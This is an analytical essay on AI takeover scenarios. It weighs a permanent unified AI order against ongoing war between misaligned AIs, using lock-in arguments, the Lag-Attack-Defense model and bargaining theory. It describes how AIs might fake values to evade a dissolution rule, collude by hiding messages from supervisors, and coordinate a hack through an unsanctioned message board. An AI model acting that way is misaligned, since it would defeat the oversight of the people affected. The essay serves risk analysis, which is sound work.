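MacAskill extends the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought. He imagines a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the document, gives that AI authority over all military and police robots, and stores copies of it in many places. As the enforcers learn and change, the world power reloads the original AI to check that the enforcers still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the American constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

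Such checks would work in a single country too, but world unity removes the outsiders who have usually ended regimes. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A dictator running a world government would never have to meet anyone who disagreed with him. MacAskill adds that a world of separate powers could also become permanent if defence became much easier than attack.

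The rulers might at first be able to secure only ten years in power, but use those years to secure another 20, and those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and warns that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

Whether a unified AI order is permanent depends on how quickly its rulers improve at keeping power. Suppose, for illustration, that each term is twice as long as the last, and that the rulers have a 10 per cent chance of losing power during the first. If that chance halves with each new term, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10 per cent per term, they are certain to fall eventually, but they still have a 35 per cent chance of getting through the first ten terms, which add up to more than 10,000 years.

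MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. Overall, he guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, and that most of the reduction will come from causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

### Applying the argument to a misaligned order

There seems to be a tension in applying this argument to a misaligned AI. Michael Plant pointed out in the forum discussion that the fear of lock-in assumes people can align AI, while the fear of AI takeover assumes they can't. Finnveden replied that alignment is probably solvable given enough time, and that the danger is not having that time. An AI that had already defeated everyone would have plenty of time to work on alignment.

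The AI would still need to solve its own alignment problem. To keep its goals, it must build helpers and successors that share them, and it may find this hard if its makers failed at it. Exact copies partly avoid the problem, because an AI that doesn't understand its own goals can still reload an earlier version of itself and ask what that version would choose. But Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a human brain might come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness, and an AI with similarly selfish goals would have the same problem.

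Drift is also possible if every copy shares a weakness. Wei Dai, another commenter, imagined a civilization committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new design would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a reasoning flaw that all the civilization's AIs share, and the design actually produces something else. A majority vote would not help, because the other AIs would be convinced too. Finnveden broadly agreed that this is an open problem for any civilization that keeps thinking about its values. He said a civilization that didn't mind being "unreasonably conservative" could forbid nearly all its AIs to do anything resembling philosophy, but he thought this a bad idea. Dai doubted that anybody could design a reliable filter, and suggested that how much value lock-in sacrifices matters more than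 whether it is feasible. If the only method sacrificed 99 per cent of what the universe could be worth, a misaligned AI might well prefer to risk some drift.

A little evidence from today's language models suggests that checking systems one at a time can miss a change in the group. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies in which models played people with assigned values and talked to one another. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9 per cent of the characters played by GPT-4o changed their values, as did 6.4 per cent of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. Yet the overall distribution of values could still end up distorted. The experiment involved nothing like an AI that keeps resetting its subordinates and comparing them with an original, so it is weak evidence about how such an order would fare over centuries.

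If a misaligned order's goals drifted, they would be unlikely to move towards what people want, because nobody would have chosen the direction and most directions lead elsewhere. The future would become harder to predict, and so less locked in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition, but people would have no more say in it than before.

A split seems more promising. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Will World Government Rot?* that people in government are freer to fight each other and enrich themselves once the threat of outside competition weakens, and that global governance might end in armed rebellion. An order that several AIs set up by treaty looks more vulnerable to such infighting than a single AI with many copies, because the parties to the treaty still have different goals. They could reduce the risk by jointly designing a new AI to enforce their compromise, as the AIs in the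 AI Futures Project scenario do with Consensus-1. If the order did split, the war might resume without people regaining the chips, factories and armies they controlled before unification.

Whoever controls a unified order might also choose to leave it open to change. MacAskill observes that even a world dictator could later give up power or think hard about his values, though MacAskill considers such reflection less likely when nobody can argue with the dictator. A misaligned AI might let people decide matters that barely affect its goals, such as local laws, but it would have reason to keep control of anything its goals depended on.

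People could try to keep the order reversible by training the AI in advance to respect a constitution that lets them dissolve it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that imposing rules this way backfires, because an advanced AI that faces modification if it disobeys would treat the rules as an outside constraint, pretend to hold them as its own values and look for ways around them. If that is right, a rule letting people end the AI's power would be among the first it tried to evade. The argument is philosophical and concerns agents that respond to reasons, and it doesn't show that every training method would produce such an AI. It would also apply to AIs that a misaligned ruler forced into service, so such a ruler would do better to rely on copies of itself that already shared its goals.

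Force looks like the least promising way to overturn the order. A general strike wouldn't hurt a government whose AIs do all the essential work. Rebels would be under surveillance, with no foreign ally and nowhere to retreat to. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity, since a clever hack might do more damage in a centralized world than in a divided one. Future generations might not want to rebel. MacAskill thinks the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse its leader, because the regime would have designed them to.

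Once the AI has secure dominance and no longer needs human labour, *e* therefore depends almost entirely on what the AI permits, which might be quite a lot. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting.

### Objections to permanence

Hanson is the best-known critic of the idea of value lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he denies that immortality produces either stable values or world domination. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it keeps changing and "consistently rots". He also doubts that a single AI would pull far enough ahead of everyone else to take over. Even if one power ruled the Earth, he expects it would meet alien competitors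 in roughly a billion years.

The examples of firms and nations are fairly weak evidence about AI, because their members die, leave and compete with outsiders, and a unified AI order could remove all of those causes of change. Software is a better example. Even unaltered programs stop working when the machines and other programs around them change, so somebody has to keep rewriting them. An order that kept growing and inventing things would also have to keep rewriting its own systems, with some risk of error each time. It could avoid that by stagnating, but stagnation might serve many goals poorly, including those of a misaligned AI.

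Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays made the case for lock-in, and in 2021 he listed it among their weakest points. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he explains why past rulers could not keep things as they were. Technology might remove ageing and death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor. It might also leave less room for improvement, giving governments less reason to change anything. He thinks military competition is the cause of change most likely to survive, because societies could go on attacking each other however advanced they became. That is a good reason to doubt lock-in while the world is divided, but it hardly applies once the world is unified, unless the unity breaks down.

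Much of this disagreement is about whether an order could last for millions or trillions of years, but that matters less to this comparison than one might expect. An order that collapsed after 500 years would not be permanent, but if it had spent those years using up the Earth or redesigning its inhabitants, its collapse would not give people back the choice they lost. To raise *e* much, a critic would need to show that people could escape the order fairly soon and still have something worth returning to. Neither Hanson nor Karnofsky tries to show that.

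### Permanent is not the same as bad

A unified AI order could be permanent because nobody is able to change it, or because those who are able to never do. The first would happen if an AI enforced a constitution even against the people who wrote it, and the second if a ruling AI could dissolve its government but had no wish to. MacAskill thinks definitions of lock-in that require escape to be impossible miss some of the central cases, in which powerful agents could alter society at any time but won't.

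People living under either order might not notice a difference, but they would need different evidence to judge how long each will last. In the first case, they need to know whether any procedure can override the enforcer. In the second, they need to know what the ruler wants and whether that might change. They could still offer the ruler a bargain or correct a factual mistake it has made, but these attempts are unlikely to work if its goals are stable and people have nothing it needs.

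A permanent order can also be good. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default, but even he can imagine locking in the protection of human rights. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from taking over later. In the running illustration, the ability to escape a bad order is worth (1 − *p*) × *r*, where *p* is the chance that unity is tolerable and *r* is the value of lasting division. That comes to 0.15 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.03 when *p* is 0.9. People who expect unity to go well therefore lose little by making it permanent, and they may gain if a way out could also help an aggressor break up a good order.

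It is hard to build an order that resists only the wrong changes. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition so that people can safely reflect on their values could itself cause lock-in. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that fixed statements of values leave AI systems structurally vulnerable, but it leaves open how to distinguish healthy development in values from drift or manipulation. A ruler who got to decide which changes were healthy could dismiss any unwelcome vote as the result of manipulation.

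### Signs that people could undo unity

Four features would suggest that a unified order is still reversible. Each can exist on paper and be worthless in practice.

| Sign | What it has to include | How it could prove empty |
|---|---|---|
| Exit rights | A group can leave and take enough land, energy and computing power to live independently. | The AI controls everything the leavers depend on, or it has shaped them so that they never want to go. |
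| Independent force | People control weapons or a means of shutting the AI down, and the AI cannot disable them. | The equipment runs on software the AI wrote, or using it would destroy what people hope to save. |
| Expiry dates | The AI's powers end on a fixed day unless people renew them. | The AI still runs the power stations and the army the next morning, and nobody can make it stop. |
| Human control of renewal | People can refuse to renew, with reliable information and a workable alternative. | The AI supplies all the information and counts the votes, or refusing would mean blackouts and famine. |

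Independent force matters most when the AI is misaligned, because the other features work only if the AI complies or someone can make it comply. But force helps only if the people who control it would use it for the right purpose. A general who controls the shutdown switch could use it to blackmail everyone else.

People could test these features by using them. One region might leave for a year, or operators might shut the AI down across a continent and see whether hospitals and farms kept working. A successful test would be encouraging, but an AI that expected to become stronger could cooperate with a small test now and refuse a larger one later. An AI with a ten-year mandate might also need only the first eight years to make the vote in the tenth meaningless. People would therefore have to repeat the tests throughout each term and check whether the AI was gaining control of the things they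 would need in order to refuse it another term.

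## Whether continuing conflict keeps humanity's choices open

People have a reason to delay a unified order that nobody can leave, provided they can still refuse it once they know more. The earlier calculation assumed they could. In a real conflict among AIs, people might never learn what kind of order was on offer, or might learn only after they had lost any say in it.

### What people could gain from division

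While several AIs are fighting, none of them can enforce its goals everywhere, so a rival may be able to overturn whatever one AI decides about people's future. Until they have enough robots, the AIs might also need people to repair the power stations, make the chips and guard the data centres, and an AI that treats these people badly may lose them to an opponent. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a forum essay, uses the biological term "mutualism" for a stable relationship in which humans and AIs each provide something the other values.

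Humanity could affect the outcome of a close contest between AIs even if it were much weaker than either. Suppose two AIs have strengths of 50 and 48, humanity has a strength of 5, and the stronger coalition always wins. Any two of the three can then beat the third, so humanity is as useful a partner as either AI, despite having only about 5 per cent of the total strength. If both AIs grow tenfold while humanity stays the same, the stronger AI has 500 against a combined 485 and can win alone. Humanity can change which AI wins only while its strength exceeds the gap between them, so if the AIs grow much faster than humanity does, even a small percentage lead becomes too large to offset. The two AIs could also combine against humanity, even at the start.

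*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), whose corresponding author is Hector Zenil of King's College London, makes a more ambitious case for division. It offers a proof that full alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general computing systems, and proposes that people instead cultivate a varied ecosystem of competing agents that they can steer. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes experiments in which Zenil's group prompted AI systems to play roles that put human welfare first, put the environment first, or had no particular values. The researchers then asked ethically provocative questions and tried to push them towards extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but also harder to correct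 once they were off course. Open-source models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers regard as a source of resilience.

These were conversations, though, not conflicts. If people can easily persuade an agent to drop a harmful position, a hostile AI can easily persuade it to adopt one. The proposal also assumes that the agents are partly aligned with various human values and that no single system is allowed to dominate. It isn't clear who could enforce that rule in a war among misaligned AIs. As for the proof, a guarantee of perfect alignment may be impossible even if people can align an AI well enough to live safely with it.

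The remaining benefit of division among AIs is that it gives humanity time. Each AI has a motive to expose its rivals' plans, and researchers might learn to identify an AI's goals more reliably or to control the hardware it runs on. How much the researchers could achieve depends on how long the balance of power between the AIs lasts.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use what they call the Lag-Attack-Defense model to work out when the first powerful AI can permanently disable the second. It has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

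- Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence. The model gives both AIs the same takeoff time.
- Lag time (*LT*) is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (*AT*) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (*DT*) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

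Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike after takeoff time + *AT*. The laggard is safe after *LT* + takeoff time + *DT*. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out, so the leader prevails if

***AT* < *LT* + *DT*.**

The laggard has to make up for its late start as well as prepare a defence. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the attack time is 100, the defence time 50 and the lag 51. If these are days, the attack comes 100 days after the leader finishes its takeoff, one day before the laggard is ready. If the AIs had fewer resources, so that attack and defence both took 50 per cent longer but the lag stayed the same, the attack would come on day 150. The laggard would have been safe since day 126, and the world would stay divided.

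Slowing both AIs by a little over 2 per cent, far less than 50 per cent, would be enough to save the laggard. If every attack and defence time is multiplied by *k*, the leader wins when *k* × (*AT* − *DT*) is less than *LT*, which here means when *k* is below 1.02. Speeding both AIs up helps the leader. If both work twice as fast, the attack takes 50 days and the laggard needs 76. A head start of fixed length matters more as AIs get faster, so a balance is less likely to last through a period of rapid progress. If defence takes at least as long as attack, the leader wins at any speed.

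Attack time also limits how long people have to act. If the leader is going to win, people have at most *AT* between the end of its takeoff and its victory, which is 100 days in the example.

Nobody knows the real values, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about them into a probability. Someone confident that the lag will be months, while attacks and defences take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. If the lag averages 15, attack time 30 and defence time 3, with fairly small spreads, the chance is only about 0.3 per cent. They make a provisional case for expecting a quick victory, based on cybersecurity, where the defender has to find nearly every weakness because an attacker needs only one. But they also cite work by Garfinkel and Dafoe suggesting that the advantage may pass to the defender as both sides invest more, and superintelligent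 AIs fighting for survival would presumably invest a great deal.

The simple version of the model makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader can attack or pursue its other goals, and the laggard can defend or pursue its other goals.
2. The leader attacks, and the laggard defends, as soon as it can.
3. Each AI knows whether it is ahead or behind.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack succeeds if the defence is unfinished and fails otherwise.
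6. There is only one round.
7. Each AI chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
8. The AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax the first four assumptions. They find that an AI is less likely to attack if it has many rivals or isn't sure that it is ahead, because an attack that leaves it undefended could be fatal. So a conflict among ten AIs that know little about each other could last much longer than the two-AI example suggests.

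War harms both sides, so rational rivals should usually prefer to agree on an outcome without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that they may fail to do so if each has private information it would gain by misrepresenting, or if neither can trust the other to keep its word. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would affect AIs, so they continue to rule out bargaining. If a lagging AI makes concessions to avoid war, the leader becomes stronger and remains just as free to attack later. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep an agreement.

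The model doesn't include people. It predicts whether one or two AIs survive, and two surviving AIs could both be hostile to humanity. Whether they would be hostile depends largely on the eighth assumption, because AIs that can make a deal with each other can do so at humanity's expense.

### Would misaligned AIs unite against people?

AIs with different goals can still gain from an alliance, unless their goals are exactly opposed, so that anything good for one is equally bad for the other. As an illustration, suppose two AIs each want all the world's resources, which are worth 100 to each of them, and people hold a tenth of those resources. If the AIs fight, the war destroys 20 and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 80, for an average of 40. If they make peace and leave people alone, they get 45 each. If they make peace and take humanity's share as well, they get 50 each, minus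 whatever they lose in taking it. Differing goals are therefore not enough to protect people. In this example, either the AIs must lose more than 10 in total by robbing people, or they must be unable to trust each other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't check its promises. In his example, people ask an AI that secretly wants paperclips to inspect a design by an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer commits itself to share half the universe with any inspector that lets the design through, a commitment the inspector can verify but the people who set up the inspection can't.

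*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes several ways AIs might come to trust one another. They might reason so similarly that each could predict the others by examining its own thinking. They might inspect one another's code, then build a successor with a weighted sum of their values and give it all their resources. They might also hide messages in ordinary text that human supervisors wouldn't notice. The post's main argument, which doesn't depend on such exotic methods, is that powerful parties tend to exploit weaker ones because the powerful can negotiate with each other faster.

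The post imagines a pre-industrial tribe visited by two rival colonial powers that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power against the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, and the colonial power considers it. But its representatives meet their rivals far more often than they meet the tribe, and they use the offer as a bargaining chip in those meetings. The rivals outbid the tribe, and the two powers end up cooperating against the tribe. Neither power particularly wanted to harm the tribe, but the tribe was absent from most of the negotiations.

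A commenter objected that this isn't how colonization went. Colonial powers raced and fought one another and cooperated very little, and native peoples took sides. Their choice of ally seems to have mattered, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The post's author asked how often the colonized ended up better off by playing both sides, and the commenter did not claim that they generally had. This evidence suggests that it is far from automatic for the strong to ally against the weak, but that the weak often lose anyway. However, the evidence comes from human empires, which were bad at making binding promises. AIs that could inspect each other's code might be much better at making them.

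The same commenter suggested that AIs partly aligned with humanity would form a coalition, with human welfare as the obvious thing to agree on, and that the misaligned AIs would unite in response. He compared this with the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Such a coalition would have some members to start with if one AI in ten turned out to be aligned, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, but none if every AI were misaligned.

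Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputes the idea that advanced AIs will inevitably collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he lists conditions that make collusion harder and argues that people can build systems that meet them. His argument concerns AIs that answer questions for people who control what information the AIs receive. An open conflict among a few powerful AIs would meet far fewer of his conditions.

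| What makes collusion harder | Question-answering systems that people design | A few AIs in open conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | People can run as many as they need | Only a few AIs matter |
| One defector can ruin the plan | Any one critic can report a bad answer | The strongest AIs may succeed without the rest |
| Different histories and opposed objectives | Designers can choose them | Probably present, with added distrust from the war |
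| Limited communication | People control the channels | The AIs can set up their own |
| One-off decisions | Each system can answer and then forget | The AIs deal with each other repeatedly |

Drexler's argument is therefore a good reason to keep AIs in narrow roles, with little memory and few ways to communicate with one another, before any conflict starts. It is much less reassuring once they have escaped those limits. Distrust might stop AIs at war from cooperating, but the war would also give them a strong incentive to overcome it.

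There is already some evidence that AI agents can organize themselves without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some agents described sacrificing themselves for the benefit of the "swarm". But the agents all came from one developer and were working on similar tasks, so they met several of the conditions that Drexler says favour collusion. Their cooperation is weak evidence of what AIs built by rival companies, with conflicting goals, would do.

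Much of the dispute is about whether AIs can make binding promises. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AIs to fight because they can't make such promises to each other, while Yudkowsky thinks they can and so expects them to combine. Neither outcome is obviously good for people. Anyone who relies on conflict to protect humanity must assume that AIs can't keep bargains with each other but will keep them with humans. This is conceivable, since an AI might honour its deal with the engineers who run its power plants while attacking a rival it can do without. But it would honour that deal because it needed the engineers, and would have no reason to once robots could replace them.

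### When division becomes permanent

Even if nobody wins or makes a deal, continuing the conflict may stop being a choice. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a completed defence works permanently, so two AIs that survive the first attack can never eliminate each other. William MacAskill explains in his Forethought essay how something similar could happen to a whole civilization.

A world is defence-dominant if it is much easier to hold territory or resources than to seize them, so that even fairly weak powers can keep what they have. In the past, new weapons eventually overcame every such advantage, including those of castles and trenches. But civilization would stop inventing new weapons if it reached technological maturity, the point at which it had invented nearly everything it ever could. If defence still had the advantage then, it might keep it indefinitely, in which case conquest would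 no longer change who ruled what.

MacAskill thinks widespread space settlement could bring this about. If star systems are very easy to defend, whoever holds them first might keep them forever, unless they give them away or trade them. The first division of space could depend on who arrived earliest, or on who was richest when it was auctioned. It might also happen soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

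Humanity's position in a frozen world would depend on what people controlled when it froze. If they had a well-defended territory with its own energy and computing power, permanent division could suit them well. If they depended on one AI or another, they might remain dependent, and no rival could free them. They might even be worse off than during the war, because an AI that no longer expects attack has less reason to court human allies.

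A freeze would also prevent people from accepting a unified order after learning that it was good. In the running illustration, waiting to learn is worth 0.65 without this risk, and lasting division is worth 0.3. Let *f* be the chance that division becomes permanent before people can use what they learn. Waiting is then worth 0.65 − 0.35*f*, compared with 0.50 for accepting unity at once. A chance of about 43 per cent that the world freezes cancels the gain from waiting, even if the war does no damage. The more someone values lasting division, the higher this threshold is.

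### The "most needed" objection

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, which is about extinction, argues that people in the worst futures would probably lack the power or the will to change course. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, taken from Siebe Rozendal's 2019 master's thesis in philosophy, sets out the reasoning more exactly. Rozendal sorts future generations by whether they could change course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. Option value exists only if a generation is both able and willing, and such a generation would seldom need the option of ending civilization. He accepts that a little option value remains, for instance if a wise and capable humanity found a good reason to think its own extinction would be for the best.

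The correlation between bad outcomes and lost control is the part of this that applies to AI conflict. Waiting helps in the running illustration only because people can refuse an intolerable order. An AI that planned such an order would have a strong reason to take away their power to refuse, while one that planned a good order might leave it alone. Suppose people keep that power in 90 per cent of the cases where the order would be tolerable but in only 10 per cent of those where it wouldn't. They keep it half the time on average, so one might expect a gain of 0.075, half the original 0.15. The actual gain is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, because the power to refuse adds nothing when people would accept the order anyway. An estimate of how much influence humans will have on average can therefore be badly misleading.

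Other parts of the objection don't apply to the choice about AI. In the extinction debate, people have to be altruistic enough to end their own civilization for the sake of others. Refusing to be ruled by a hostile AI takes only ordinary self-interest, so motivation should be much less of a problem. The extinction debate also concerns distant descendants whose values may be very different from ours, while the choice about AI might fall to people alive now or to their children, and we know a fair amount about what they want.

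The objection also doesn't favour unity by itself. The argument for preventing extinction compares having some future decision-makers with having none, but under either AI conflict or a unified order, people may survive without being able to decide anything. Using the objection against conflict would require showing that people lose control sooner or more completely in a war than under unity. A commenter on the post observed that its title could mislead readers into thinking that option value fails in general, when the post is about one use of it.

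Leaving options open also leaves bad options open, which is a greater concern during a conflict. A desperate government could use its remaining influence to help the worst of the AIs win because that AI had offered it weapons.

### Three tests of a usable option

Division gives people a usable option only if decisive information arrives in time and people understand it and can act on it.

War is a poor setting for learning what an AI wants. AIs with completely different goals would behave in much the same way while they were fighting, because they would all want chips, energy, security and allies. Their goals would show most clearly after one of them had won, when it was too late. Rivals might expose each other's secrets, but they would also have reason to invent some. Suppose an AI would publish evidence of a rival's murderous plans 90 per cent of the time if the plans existed, and 80 per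 cent of the time if they didn't and it had to forge the evidence. Someone who thought the plans were 50 per cent likely should raise that to only 53 per cent on seeing the evidence. An accusation is informative only if an AI would be much less likely to make it when it was false, perhaps because people could check it for themselves or because lying would badly damage the accuser.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that nobody can read a large AI's numerical parameters well enough to tell whether it is planning to kill us. He adds that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The investigation of the OpenAI agents is a milder example of the problem. Mother Jones reports that the investigators had too much material to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part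 in the hacks. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. Drexler answers that people don't have to understand everything themselves if competing AIs examine each plan and point out its faults. That might work well with AIs that people have kept from colluding, but it is much less promising if the only available experts are the AIs fighting the war.

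**Can people act on what they learn?** Rozendal suggests that changing course probably requires being able both to alter the physical world and to coordinate with others. People who control some of the chips or power supplies that an AI needs may be able to do the first but not the second. If two enemy countries depend on different AIs for their defence, both populations could know that unity under either AI would be a disaster and still be afraid to disarm first. People would also have to be strong enough to tip the balance when the information reached them, as in the example with strengths of 50, 48 and 5.

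In a hypothetical case, people need 40 days to obtain decisive evidence about the leading AI, 30 days to verify it and 60 days to agree on a response and carry it out. If they start when the leader finishes its takeoff, they will finish on day 130. If the attack time is 100 days, the leader will already have won by then, but if it is 150 days, they will finish 20 days before it strikes.

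## How war destroys options

In the last example, the people gathering evidence were still alive and working on day 130. A war between AI systems could kill them before then, or leave them alive but without the power station, army or parliament they would need to act on the evidence.

### What war can take away

People can use an option only if they are alive, the planet can feed them, they have the knowledge and machinery to act, and they have institutions through which enough of them can agree. These conditions recover from war at very different speeds, if at all.

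Populations usually grow back. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and had regained its pre-war population by the mid-1950s. England took far longer to recover from the Black Death and later outbreaks of plague, which killed something like half its people. It didn't regain its earlier numbers until the seventeenth century. Extinction is the one loss that nobody can treat as a delay, because nothing recovers from it.

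Environmental damage from a nuclear war could kill far more people than the weapons themselves. In a 2022 article in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues simulated the climate, crops and fisheries after nuclear wars of different sizes. They estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Most of the soot blocking the sun would clear within about ten years, but stored food would run out long before then. Other modellers dispute how much soot would rise high enough to stay there for years. Some damage would last much longer. Extinct species don't return, and after past mass extinctions biodiversity took millions of years to recover.

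AI systems would have less reason than governments to avoid this kind of harm. They don't need food, and Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that biological weapons may not affect them. He also notes that data centres may be in cities, so an attack on an AI could kill many people even if they weren't the target.

Industry can recover surprisingly fast. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) found that most of the Japanese cities devastated by American bombing in the Second World War had returned to their old place in the ranking by size within about 15 years. But Japan still had its engineers and could trade with countries that had not been bombed. After a worldwide war there might be no such countries. Making advanced chips takes materials and machines from several continents. It also takes skills that workers learn mostly from each other, so the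 people with those skills may be harder to replace than the buildings.

Decision-making institutions can also be rebuilt within a decade or so, given help. West Germany adopted a constitution in 1949, four years after Germany's defeat, and the occupation formally ended in 1955. But the occupiers wanted a working democracy there, and a misaligned AI that had conquered a country would not. Institutions might also fail before much else did, because a government under attack by machines that act in seconds will be tempted to let its own machines respond without human approval.

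The option depends on how fast people recover compared with the AIs. Suppose a war destroys half of everything on all sides, and people need 15 years to rebuild while the surviving AIs need two. People would be weaker relative to the AIs in year three than on the day the war ended, even though they had been recovering the whole time.

### The bargaining theory of war

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so rational opponents could do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division they expect a war to produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. He then asked what could stop rational leaders from reaching one.

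In the simple version of the theory that Goldstein uses, A and B dispute a pot of resources worth 1. Let *w* be the probability that A would win a war, and *d* the share of the pot that the war would destroy. Then:

- fighting is worth *w* × (1 − *d*) to A;
- fighting is worth (1 − *w*) × (1 − *d*) to B;
- the two add up to 1 − *d*.

A peaceful division shares out the whole pot, including the fraction *d* that war would destroy, so some division always leaves both sides better off than fighting. With even odds and *d* at 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer peace whenever A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6. The range of acceptable deals is *d* wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

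However, only losses that the two sides care about count towards *d*. Two AIs could fight a war that killed everyone on Earth and lose only 2 per cent of what they valued, if the only losses they cared about were chips and power stations. The theory's usual reassurance, that nobody wants a ruinous war, therefore covers only wars that would be ruinous for the AIs.

Fearon found two main ways for bargaining to fail. One is hidden information. Suppose each side believes that it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If *d* is 0.2, each expects 0.56 from fighting and will refuse anything less, but no division of the pot gives 0.56 to both. They could compare what they know, but neither can simply believe the other, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

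Two optimists can't agree if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1/(1 − *d*), which is 1.25 here. If war would destroy half of the pot, the limit rises to 2. Neither estimate can be higher than 1, so overconfidence alone could not rule out a deal.

The other obstacle is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. This is most dangerous when power is shifting. In a made-up example, A and B dispute something that yields 1 a year for 11 years. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 30 per cent from next year, and a war permanently destroys a fifth of the yield.

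| | Calculation | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks now | 0.6 × 0.8 × 11 | 5.28 |
| A keeps the peace, and B gives it everything this year | 1 + 10 × (0.3 × 0.8) | 3.40 |
| A and B split the yield equally every year | 0.5 × 11 | 5.50 |

B expects 3.52 from a war now, so both sides would prefer the equal split. But once B is stronger, it can cut A's share to 0.24 a year, which is all that A could then get by fighting. A foresees this and attacks, so war breaks out even though both sides know the odds exactly. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power like this one lie behind several causes of war that seem different, including the advantage of striking first and disputes over territory that would make its holder stronger.

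*The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, adds the "costs of peace" as a further cause. If deterring a rival forever costs more than defeating it once, war can be the cheaper choice. The notes also list stakes that the two sides can't divide, but Powell argues that a mutually acceptable bargain exists even then. For example, the sides could draw lots for the prize, with the odds matched to their chances in a war, but they would lack a way to make the loser accept the result.

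### Which causes would persist between AI systems

Goldstein argues that these obstacles would be unusually severe in a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. Some would weaken if both sides were AIs.

He gives many reasons why humans and AIs would disagree about who would win. Tests of AI ability don't translate into chances of victory, the weapons would be new, there would be no record of earlier wars to consult, and the two sides might analyse the same evidence differently. Many people might also refuse to believe that an AI could beat them. AIs judging each other would probably avoid that last mistake, and they might be able to simulate a war in detail before starting one. But they would have just as little history to learn from, and some of their best weapons would be hard to reveal. An AI that proves it can break into a rival's computers also shows the rival what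 to repair, so it may prefer to keep the weakness secret and let the rival underestimate it.

Shifts in power look more dangerous between AIs. Goldstein expects AI abilities to grow with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps much faster once AIs improve themselves. In a war between AIs, both sides could be growing this way, and each might fear that its rival was a week from a breakthrough. Concessions would be risky too, since many of the things they would bargain over, such as chip factories, would make whichever side held them more powerful.

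How far a war spreads also matters. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. A side that wages total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3 and leaves the opponent with nothing. With these values, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to show restraint too. Human enemies have often kept wars limited by relying on focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons.

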